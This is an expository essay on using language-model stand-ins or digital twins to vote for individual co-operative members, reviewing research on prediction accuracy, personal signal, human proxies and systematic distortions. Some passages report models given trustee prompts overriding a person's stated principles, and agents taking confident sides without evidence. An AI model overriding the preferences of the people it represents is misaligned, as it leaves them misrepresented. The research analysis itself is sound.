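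The trustees did better on policies where experts agree. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and across all these policies, Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' default views on these policies almost always matched the experts' already, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned their way to the expert position or drifted to the models' defaults. The results on contested policies make drift a real possibility.

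The trustee prompts changed the time horizon, and they also asked about a person's well-being instead of how she would vote. Another biography describes Margaret, a staunch Republican in poor health. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored a yes at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and a no at 50 and 40. No value of α produces a no vote, because her belief in self-reliance counts for little in an estimate of how much the pension would help her. People often vote against their own material interests on principle, and a trustee of this kind would overrule them.

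The experiment used biographies written by a language model instead of real voters, so nobody knows whether the delegates predicted correctly or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. The models are also old, and newer ones may have different default views. Still, the experiment shows how much a stand-in's votes can depend on a few words in its instructions. A co-operative that admits stand-ins and the members they represent should both find out which role each stand-in has been told to play.

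### When she has no settled view

So far the member in flat 14 has had an opinion, though a badly informed one, but people often have none. In the 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same political questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on such questions and answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer.

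Christopher Achen replied that most people's attitudes are stable but that vague questions measure them badly. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) suspected that neither account was complete. In a telephone survey, they asked Americans what came to mind about three issues, including whether government should guarantee everyone a good standard of living, and interviewed them again about a month later. Over the two interviews, around two-thirds of people gave reasons on both sides of an issue. Zaller and Feldman concluded that people have partly conflicting concerns, and that their answer depends on how they understand the question that day.

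These explanations have different consequences for a stand-in. If the member in flat 14 answers at random, she has no opinion to represent. If the question was vague, the stand-in needs to ask her a clearer one. If she is torn, her record may contain good evidence for both votes, and a model that picks one hides her conflict, which is the most important thing about her position.

People's moral judgements about individual cases can be unstable too, not only their views on remote political questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online volunteers which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Each session included the same six pairs of patients among many others, with the order changed to make them harder to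 recognise. People departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 chose the same patient every time in all six pairs.

Haste doesn't seem to explain this. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They could also go back and correct each choice, but did so less than 2% of the time. A person's answers varied most when the two patients were nearly equal by that person's own priorities, which the researchers estimated from the person's other choices.

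This inconsistency is a problem for anyone who builds a value model from a single interview. When Boerstler and colleagues trained separate models on the same person's answers from different sessions, the models made significantly different predictions about new pairs. The stand-in for the resident of flat 14 might vote differently depending on which day she answered its questions. Her inconsistency also limits how accurate any model of her can appear in a test.

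### Do language models notice when preferences settle nothing?

A record can also be clear and consistent but still leave a question open. Suppose the member in flat 14 has ranked four repairs in the order roof, lift, boiler, bicycle shed, and the board can afford either the roof and the shed or the lift and the boiler. Her ranking doesn't determine which pair she prefers, because the first contains her favourite and least favourite repairs and the second contains the two in between. Her choice depends on how much more she cares about the roof than about the lift, which she has never said.

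*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b on questions of this form. In the main test, the models answered that the ranking didn't settle the choice in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of ranking. They nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked single item, even when the other bundle contained more than 20 items, and seldom mentioned that this relied on an assumption. All four answered almost every comparable question correctly when the ranking did settle it, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain these results.

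In another test, the models read a list of preferences between pairs of items and had to work out whether a chain of these preferences connected two given items. When no chain existed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported this at most 13% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues then offered "not enough information" as a multiple-choice answer, and all four models chose it every time it was correct.

With the extra option, Claude's accuracy on questions that a long chain did settle fell from 100% to 33%, while Gemini's stayed at 100%. GPT-5.2 had done well on questions where no chain existed, but it missed most of the long chains that did exist. A stand-in that often abstains may be cautious, or it may have failed to read the record properly. To find out which, a developer has to test it both on questions the record settles and on questions it doesn't.

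Letting the models write and run code didn't help with the bundles, because they built the same assumption into their programs and got every undetermined comparison wrong. Newer models may do better, but a co-operative would need to test them on undetermined comparisons, because ordinary accuracy tests contain only questions that have an answer.

Moral choices show a similar pattern. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between kidney patients in 14 cases that people had already judged. People picked the less popular patient 17% of the time. The models, which judged each case 60 times, picked that patient between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Some of this gap is expected because the human figure reflects disagreement among many people, while a stand-in represents only one. More tellingly, the models rarely used a coin toss when offered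 one, although people often want a way to express indecision. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but still not in quite the same cases as people.

### What a faithful stand-in should do then

A stand-in should first check whether the gap in the record affects the vote. Suppose the member in flat 14 has never compared the lift with the boiler. If every plausible way of filling that gap leads to the same vote, the stand-in can cast it. Otherwise, it should ask her about the gap directly. "Would you give up the lift to get the boiler done this year?" is more useful than asking for her views on repairs again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes that AI agents in general should stop and seek human confirmation when a request is ambiguous enough, even if it looks harmless.

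If the stand-in can't reach her, its response should depend on what the group needs. In a written opinion, it can report that she wants the roof repaired, worries about her neighbours' rent and hasn't decided which matters more. In a ranked ballot, it can give the order she is sure of and leave the rest tied, if the rules allow ties. If the ballot requires a single choice, it should normally abstain.

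However, an abstention can change the result. In the three-way rent ballot, the 8% rise won on first choices by one vote, so a single abstention among its supporters would produce a tie. If the co-operative's rules required a majority of all members, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against the rise. The group needs to decide in advance how to treat abstentions by stand-ins, and should count them separately so that everyone can see how many votes were missing.

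The stand-in could also vote at random, with odds that match how often she would choose each option. Suppose she would choose 8% on six days out of ten and 4% on the other four. A stand-in that always votes for 8% would match her choice 60% of the time, while one that votes with her odds would match it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The first would score higher on an accuracy test, even though its votes don't reflect her doubt. But if all 101 members had the same odds as her, stand-ins that always voted for 8% would produce a vote of 101 to 0, while the members themselves would split about 61 to 40. Hosseini and colleagues warn of this kind of artificial consensus.

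Copying her odds is the right choice in a simulation, where the board wants to know how the members would split. It is harder to defend in a real ballot, because her vote would depend on a random number and the group couldn't tell that she was undecided.

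## How well can a model predict one person's answers?

Claude Opus 5.5 chose the same answer as the person it was simulating on 72.8% of survey questions when it had a two-hour interview and a long questionnaire to work from. Park and colleagues report this in the latest version of their study of 1,052 Americans. A stand-in for flat 14 that did equally well would be wrong on roughly one question in four. To judge whether that is good, the co-operative would also need to know how often the member repeats her own answers, and how often a model that knew nothing about her would be right.

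### Three ways to score a model

Raw accuracy is the share of held-out questions on which the model gives the same answer as the person. Held-out questions are ones the person has answered but the model has not seen. Park and colleagues count only exact matches on their survey questions, while other researchers give credit for near misses. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives a prediction of 6 a score of 0.83 when the person's real answer on a seven-point scale is 5. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

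Normalised accuracy is a model's raw accuracy divided by the person's self-consistency, which is how often they give the same answer when asked again later. If a model matches 60% of someone's answers and that person repeats 80% of them, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.75. This is meant to avoid penalising a model for missing answers that the person would change themselves.

A stand-in's accuracy can exceed the person's self-consistency, though. The undecided member who would choose the 8% rise on six days out of ten repeats her own choice only 52% of the time. A stand-in that always voted for 8% would match her 60% of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 1.15 (60% divided by 52%).

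A model can also do well on both scores by predicting what most people think. Suppose the board asks 100 members a series of yes-or-no questions, and 75 of them say yes to each. A program that answers yes for everybody, using no information about any individual member, has a raw accuracy of 75%. If members repeat their own answers 85% of the time when asked again, the program's normalised accuracy is 0.88. The table compares this program with two others.

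| Model | Right about the 75 who say yes | Right about the 25 who say no | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Personal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes for everyone | 75 | 0 | 75% | 0.88 | none |
| Says yes for 75 members picked at random | about 56 | about 6 | about 63% | 0.74 | about 0 |
| Can partly tell members apart | 60 | 15 | 75% | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The random program gets the overall split exactly right but would be useless as a stand-in for any one person. The program that answers yes for everyone is always wrong about the members who say no. Only the last program's answers give some indication of who those members are, and neither kind of accuracy shows this.

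The last column does. Personal signal measures how well predictions track who differs from the average, once the average itself is removed. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, define it for experiments in which different people see different versions of a question:

ρ = Corr( *Y* − E[*Y* | *T*], *Ŷ* − E[*Ŷ* | *T*] )

*Y* is a person's real answer, *Ŷ* is the model's prediction and *T* is the version she saw. The formula subtracts each version's average from both *Y* and *Ŷ*, then correlates what is left. A value of 1 means the predictions follow individual differences perfectly, and 0 means they contain no information about those differences. In an ordinary survey everyone sees the same version, so personal signal is the correlation across people on one question.

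A high personal signal isn't enough either, because a stand-in must match both the overall level of members' answers and the differences between them. If a model predicted that every member wanted a rent rise exactly two points higher than she did, its personal signal would be a perfect 1, but every prediction would be wrong.

### What interviews add

Park and colleagues tested their simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey that covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. They removed each target question from the model's input and did not test the model on survey questions that closely resembled one in the interview. The participants answered everything again two weeks later, which let the researchers measure how consistent each person's own answers were.

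| Source of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from common answer to self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| One-paragraph self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Questionnaires | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and questionnaires | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
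| The same record, with a smaller fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Each normalised figure here is one average divided by another. Other papers still quote figures from earlier versions of the study, such as 0.83 for interviews and 0.74 for demographics alone.

Giving everyone the most common answer scores a normalised accuracy of 0.75, so a score of 0.76 is only slightly better. The last column corrects for this baseline. By that measure, a demographic profile barely helps predict an individual's answers, while an interview closes half of the gap between the baseline and the person's own consistency, and the full record closes two-thirds. Park and colleagues found further support for this by comparing each simulation with a generic one given no information about the person. Simulations given only a demographic profile matched the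 generic one 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Those given the full record matched the generic one 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time.

Other studies have found that models given thin records do as badly or worse. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a simple demographic lookup scored 58.9% on the General Social Survey, and none of the four language models beat it. All four scored well below the equivalent baseline on the World Values Survey. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.027 between a model's predictions and individuals' answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey. An ordinary regression on age, gender, education, income and political position did much better. On how people felt about their household income, the correlation was 0.47 for the regression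 and −0.15 for the model, which means the model tended to rank people in the wrong order.

The interviews helped partly because they contained some of the answers. Participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The two-hour interviews could also have been much shorter. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes of interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Shorter interviews would make it much more practical for the co-operative to interview all 101 members.

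Some of the success doesn't depend on language models. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, reached 72.6% using people's demographics and their other survey answers. Opus did as well without other participants' answers to the same question, which the trees were trained on and which a co-operative wouldn't have for a new motion.

The participants were all English-speaking Americans, and only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data first.

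### Accurate twins with almost no personal signal

The other large test of rich records is Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. As Kinzinger and Hartmann describe it, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. The questions covered 19 personality tests, 11 tests of thinking ability, a set of economic choices, 21 classic experiments on biased judgement and a study of what people would buy at given prices. The researchers gave a language model some of each person's answers and had it predict 88 others, from 17 tasks. Its raw accuracy was 71.7%. People repeated their own answers 81.7% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

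The imaginary program that says yes for everyone would get the same score, so the score could reflect much or little knowledge of individuals. In a later mega-study on the same dataset, predictions of individuals' answers from the full record were no more accurate than predictions from 14 demographic facts.

Wang and colleagues took the published predictions for 12 of the experiments and calculated the personal signal in each. The median was 0.028. Ten of the 12 values were below 0.10, and the best was 0.260.

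One of the experiments tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The change of wording shifted the real participants' answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins seemed to behave much like people. But the personal signal was 0.003. Shuffling the predictions among all the participants who saw the same wording would have left the effect identical and made the predictions about individuals no worse. In the experiment with the highest personal signal, the twins' answers gave some indication of who would score above others, but the average effect went in the wrong direction.

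Wang and colleagues asked whether twins could replace some of a study's participants, which they call statistical substitutability. Only personal signal helps with this. Researchers can correct an error in the average by comparing some of the predictions with real answers, but the correction can't add missing information about individuals. At best, the predictions reduce the variance of an estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the personal signal. The strongest signal, 0.260, gives a reduction of 6.7%, about the same as recruiting 7% more people. Making up for a 10% shortfall in participants would take a signal of about 0.32, which no experiment reached. Standing in for one person is harder still, because a board can't use other people's answers to correct the predicted vote of an absent member.

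The published twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, but a better model might not have changed much. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the 17 tasks with several newer models. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations across people on a single question were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers. Correlations across questions for a single person were much higher, but they can be high even when a model captures nothing specific to that person. Some products and policies are more popular than others, so a model that predicts the usual ranking will correlate well with nearly everybody's answers.

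The same problem arises when the record consists of a person's own writing. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They also tested the models without the posts. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, the small model Gemma had an average error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. The posts helped GPT-4 somewhat, reducing its error from 0.58 to 0.50. But its average error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, so a model could do well on average by assuming that everyone did.

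### Opinions are easier to predict than behaviour

These findings disagree partly because of how the studies scored predictions. A model can be right 72% of the time whether its predictions depend heavily on information about the individual or not at all. The studies also asked about different things.

Park and colleagues offer the clearest comparison, because they tested the same people, records and model on both attitudes and behaviour. The interview and questionnaires raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by 12 points over a demographic profile. On personality traits, which also used a scale from 1 to 5, they cut the average error from 0.65 to 0.47. People's own answers two weeks apart differed by 0.30. The interview and questionnaires didn't help in five economic games with real money, in which participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from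 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with a demographic profile, 0.29 with the full record, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own repeated choices differed by 0.21, so a model had some room to do better.

Most of the experiments in Twin-2K-500 are even further from a person's opinions. They test whether an irrelevant number influences an estimate, or whether money already spent affects a decision. Psychologists designed them to reveal tendencies that people share, and a person's views on religion or taxes reveal little about how strongly she has those tendencies. Her answers may also vary by chance, which limits how well any model can predict them. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at only 0.25, even a perfect model of their stable tendencies can't achieve a correlation above 0.5, the square root of 0.25, with their answers. But chance variation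 can't easily explain a median correlation of 0.028 unless the answers were almost pure noise.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the subject matter made a difference, using a study of 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans who had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. The signal was stronger on these questions, where party identity obviously matters. GPT-5.4 did best, but its average of 0.222 over four measures is still low for a favourable case. GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.190, much better than its weak results in Twin-2K-500. This suggests that the type of question mattered more than the age of the model.

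Models can predict better from longer records on everyday matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years. They had more than 900 answers from each person and tested the twins on 183 others. The highest correlation across people was 0.590, more than twice the best result in the behavioural experiments. The highest accuracy was 78.8%, with credit for near misses. The survey covers people's circumstances as well as their opinions, and facts about someone's job or household are probably easier than opinions to infer from other facts. Gudiño-Rosero's fine-tuned models predicted Brazilian voters' policy choices better than a rule based on the voters' political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons.

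The rent vote falls between these cases. It is a question of policy and fairness, like many in the General Social Survey, but the member in flat 14 also has money at stake, like a player in an economic game. If her stand-in predicted her general opinions well, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't establish how well it could predict this vote. Her past votes on rent and repairs would make a better test.

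### Newer models and better records

Newer general models don't always predict individuals better. Between successive versions tested by Wang and colleagues, personal signal rose slightly for GPT, rose from almost nothing for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen. Training on people's real answers seems to help more. In Park and colleagues' study, the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 69.0% from the full record before fine-tuning, well below Opus, and 75.2% afterwards, above Opus. Fine-tuned on demographic profiles instead, it reached only 62.2%, so the training worked only with a rich record.

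Chiron, a model from November 2026, takes this approach further. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained it on more than a million answers and choices, mostly from psychological questionnaires and attitude surveys. When tested on new people in 29 areas, it had an average accuracy of 50.4%, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. These figures are lower than those on the General Social Survey partly because some questions had many possible answers, such as a ten-point scale for how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes. Chiron had the advantage of having trained on other people's answers in 25 of the 29 areas. But it started as an open model with 35 billion parameters, so the frontier models' greater general ability evidently didn't make up for the lack of such training.

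Developers can also improve the record. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that accuracy and correlation both rose as they added material, though the last quarter added little. Relevance may matter more than length. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers to personality questions, using only the most relevant parts of the record worked nearly as well as using all of it.

Two studies from 2026 reorganised the Twin-2K-500 histories to make the relevant parts easier for a model to use. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) divided each person's history into background, decision-making and values. In a test with 100 people and two small versions of GPT-5.4, predictions from these profiles were 1.27 and 1.19 percentage points more accurate than predictions from the raw transcripts. Most of the gain came from the part on values, which included budgets,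 attitudes to risk and concern for others. Adding the part on decision-making brought no significant overall gain. The improvement was mainly in predicting purchases, which made up a third of the scored answers. When the researchers weighted the 17 tasks equally, only one of the two models still showed a significant overall gain.

The same team then had a system work out which parts of a person's history mattered for purchases (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*). The system tried six possible influences and kept two, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, which it drew from only seven survey questions. For 30 new people and 20 new products, accuracy rose from about 57% to 62% measured against people's first answers, and from 56% to 63% against their second. People gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases, so normalised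 accuracy reached about 0.73, but tossing a coin on these yes-or-no questions would score 0.59.

These gains are small, but they suggest how a co-operative might interview its members. Asking the member in flat 14 a few questions about what she could afford, and what she would give up to keep her neighbours in the building, may improve a model's predictions more than spending another hour on her life story.

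### How well do relatives do?

A model that is wrong about one question in four might still predict a person's answers better than the human who would otherwise speak for them. The best evidence on human proxies comes from medicine. When a patient can't make decisions, most American states direct doctors to ask a relative or chosen representative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers test these proxies by describing an imaginary illness, asking the patient which treatments she would accept, and separately asking the proxy to predict her answers.

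In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) draw on a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were correct in about 68% of cases, and representatives chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with individual results ranging from 33% to 100%.

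Shalowitz and colleagues then compared the proxies with a crude rule that ignores who the patient is. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%.

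The relatives may still have known something about the patients, since two predictors can be equally accurate when only one of them can tell people apart, as with the imaginary programs above. But *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patients and their proxies that covered treatments for a stroke, gives little reason for optimism. Proxies were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The proxies identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.18, the highest in any of the four scenarios.

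Evidence is mixed on whether proxies predict a patient's wishes more accurately after discussing them in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it made no difference, and *I Wish I Knew*, which looks at older couples, draws a similar conclusion from earlier research. However, the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

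Some relatives may also be judging what is best for the patient rather than predicting what she would choose. According to a survey cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, 78% of proxies gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. In the terms used for representatives, they were acting as trustees, and they would score lower for it on a test of whether they match the patient's choice. The study itself found that people's life stories were a poor guide to the treatment they would want at the end of life. Park and colleagues' interviews also contained life stories, but they were used to predict answers to survey questions that were closer to everyday opinions.

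Because relatives do no better than a crude rule, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a computer program, now called a patient preference predictor, that would predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Twenty-one of the 26 experienced proxies interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported the idea. The other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A personalised predictor would add the patient's own writings or past decisions to the data on similar people, which would make it a stand-in for the patient in medical choices. It would be worth the trouble only if it could identify patients like the four whose refusal the proxies missed.

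The relatives' 68% and the simulations' 72.8% can't be compared directly. The medical questions mostly had two possible answers, while random guessing on the General Social Survey was right only 35% of the time. The people and topics also differed. A fair comparison for the member in flat 14 would ask her stand-in and the neighbour who would otherwise hold her proxy the same held-out questions, including some on which she disagrees with most of the building.

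## How does a stand-in go wrong, and how would that show?

When a stand-in gets one question in four wrong, its errors may follow a pattern. If one language model stands in for all 101 members and misjudges many of them in the same direction, the errors add up in the vote instead of cancelling out. Errors with a pattern are also easier to look for, because each kind shows up differently.

### The digital twin mega-study

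Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, searched broadly for such patterns. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, misinformation and taxes, and 1,784 took part. Each person's digital twin, GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then answered the same questions in the same experimental conditions. The researchers pre-registered the studies (filed their plans before collecting data) and specified 164 outcomes on which to compare people with their twins. Many of the experiments were new, so the model couldn't have learned their results from published papers.

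They also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with an "empty persona", a prompt with no information about the person. Accuracy here gives credit for near misses, and the correlation is calculated across people for each question.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
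| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving a model more than 500 of a person's answers raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over giving it no information. The answers helped more with telling people apart, though the correlation remained low.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. The records may have been part of the problem. A standard statistical model, trained on the same records and on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, still had a correlation below 0.29. The questions were also harder than those in the German household survey, where Kinzinger and Hartmann reached 0.590, so these figures aren't an upper limit for all stand-ins.

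Experts were poor at predicting how the twins would behave. For five of the experiments, 68 academics, managers, students and others saw the average answers of people and twins in the control group, then estimated the averages in the treatment group. The 95% confidence interval of their estimates contained the real effect on people in all five experiments, but the effect on the twins in only two. A board that understands its members well may still be unable to predict what their stand-ins will do.

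Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. The twins differed too little from one another, relied on demographic stereotypes, were more accurate for some groups than for others, shared certain ideological leanings, and were more rational and better informed than the people they modeled. This analysis was exploratory because the registered plan had no hypotheses about how the twins would go wrong.

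### Answers pulled towards the default view

Adding a member's record moves the answer away from the model's default view, but often not far enough. In the mega-study, the twins' answers were closer on average to the empty persona's than to those of the people they modeled, with differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment with invented voters suggested that trustee prompts can strengthen the pull toward the default view.

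When many stand-ins stay close to one default, they vary too little. The twins' answers had a smaller spread than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If the members of the co-operative wanted rises from 0% to 12%, their stand-ins' answers might range only from 3% to 6%. The board can see this by comparing the two spreads, but a realistic spread doesn't necessarily mean that the stand-ins are accurate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), a reanalysis of the mega-study, found that fine-tuning widened the typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human one. But the fine-tuned model explained only 1.7% of the variation between people on particular questions, down from 4.3% before fine-tuning.

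The default view also leans in particular directions. The twins were more willing than their people to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more favourable to government regulation of fees, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. In one experiment, people tended to stay with whichever energy plan the researchers had preselected for them, but the twins didn't. In a famous experiment on organ donation, which was probably in the model's training data, the twins strongly favoured the preselected option and the people showed no such tendency. The twins also showed far more knowledge of the fees that companies charge. A stand-in for the member in flat 14 could go wrong in the same way, by voting as if she had read the surveyor's report.

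### Stereotypes

A model's training text links age, income and politics to typical opinions, and the model can easily treat these links as stronger than they are. A person's earlier opinions are more direct evidence of their views. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that demographic facts and earlier opinions both tended to improve predictions, and that combining them worked best for most kinds of belief.

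When models stereotype people, simulated groups are further apart than real ones. In the General Social Survey, political views account for about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models that *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested. For confidence in banks, they account for about 1.5% among people and up to 67% in the models. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. Simulated groups can be too far apart even when answers vary too little overall, if most of the remaining variation follows group lines.

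Those models had only demographic profiles to work from. The twins in the mega-study had long records, but their answers were still closer to the demographic version's (a difference of 0.132) than to their own person's (0.252). Part of the gap between those two figures is unavoidable, since people's answers vary from day to day and both sets of simulated answers came from the same model. The twins also exaggerated how strongly liberals supported price regulation, which those reasons explain less well.

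### Confident answers without evidence

When a record contains nothing relevant to a question, a model usually answers anyway, probably because its developers trained it to be helpful and people find indecisive replies unhelpful. Fell (2026) saw this in a small study of household energy, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*. Twelve people in the United Kingdom each helped to build an agent through a survey and an interview of about an hour. Each person and their agent later answered a new set of questions separately. The people sometimes neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but the agents always took a side, and they took strong positions more often than the people did.

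One question, which the interviews had not covered, was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits for the grid. When the agents lacked details, they tended to appeal to the person's "core values". A shift from the details of someone's life to general principles is therefore a warning sign.

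A model's stated confidence is a weaker guide. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered legal questions, some of which had no correct option. It chose an option for 60% of those, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Ignoring answers with confidence below 0.90 removed many of the errors, but developers need questions with known answers to find a suitable threshold.

Giving a stand-in the option to abstain doesn't always help either. Hosseini and colleagues' models always chose "not enough information" when it was correct, but in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of medical questions, models seldom chose a similar option after the researchers removed the right answer. A developer should also test abstention by having the stand-in vote, rather than by asking whether it should abstain. Every model in *DelegationBench* (2026) consulted the user less often when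 carrying out a task than when judging whether someone should consult the user.

### Old opinions and leading questions

A stand-in can go wrong when the person's views change after they are recorded. One of Fell's participants opposed a social tariff (cheaper energy for poorer households) in the interview, and the agent's description included this. In the later survey, the agent followed its description and opposed a proposal with such a tariff, but the participant was now neutral. In a case like this, the stand-in's reasons may still sound right to anyone who knew the person a year ago, so the date of the evidence is a better clue to the error than the reasons are.

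Some recorded views are unreliable from the start because the interviewer's wording helped to produce them. If an interviewer asks the member in flat 14 whether she wants "to protect tenants from an 8% rise", she will probably think first of her neighbours' finances. If he asks whether she wants "to stop the leaks for good", she will think of her ceiling. Either answer can be sincere, but the stand-in may treat it as her settled opinion. The problem shows when she holds a position only under one wording of the question.

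An AI interviewer can also introduce an opinion and then record it as the participant's. Another of Fell's participants wanted to tie the social tariff to using power at certain times, partly so that people wouldn't watch television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would find this difficult, and the participant praised it for capturing "everything that I would want". If an interviewer adds that reaction to the record, the agent's suggestion becomes evidence of what the participant thinks.

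The wording of the motion can also influence a model more than it influences people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared how real and simulated people reacted to news-style texts that framed issues such as crime and healthcare in a particular way. Real people's opinions moved by 0.10 standard deviations on average, while those of people simulated by a Qwen model using demographic profiles moved by 0.64. An improved method reduced the simulated shift to between 0.39 and 0.48, still about four times the human effect.

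### Checking one member's stand-in

Suppose the member in flat 62 is 71 and lives on a small pension. His age and income suggest he would oppose a higher rent, but he supports the 8% rise. He once lived in a block whose owners put off repairs until everyone had to move out. He told this story in his interview, and he voted for a higher service charge when the lift needed replacing. Even so, his stand-in votes against the rise. Five checks can help find out why.

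**Swap the record.** The board keeps the question the same and gives the model another member's record, with her permission. The member in flat 30 is 35 and well paid, but she opposes the rise because she will move abroad within a year. With her record, the stand-in votes yes. That might suggest it responds to people's records as it should, although the vote is wrong for her too. To see which part of the record matters, the board exchanges the two members' ages and incomes separately from their interviews and past votes:

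| | Age and income from flat 62 | Age and income from flat 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and votes from flat 62 | No | Yes |
| Interview and votes from flat 30 | No | Yes |

A faithful stand-in would vote yes across the top row and no across the bottom row. This stand-in's vote depends only on age and income, so it stereotypes both members.

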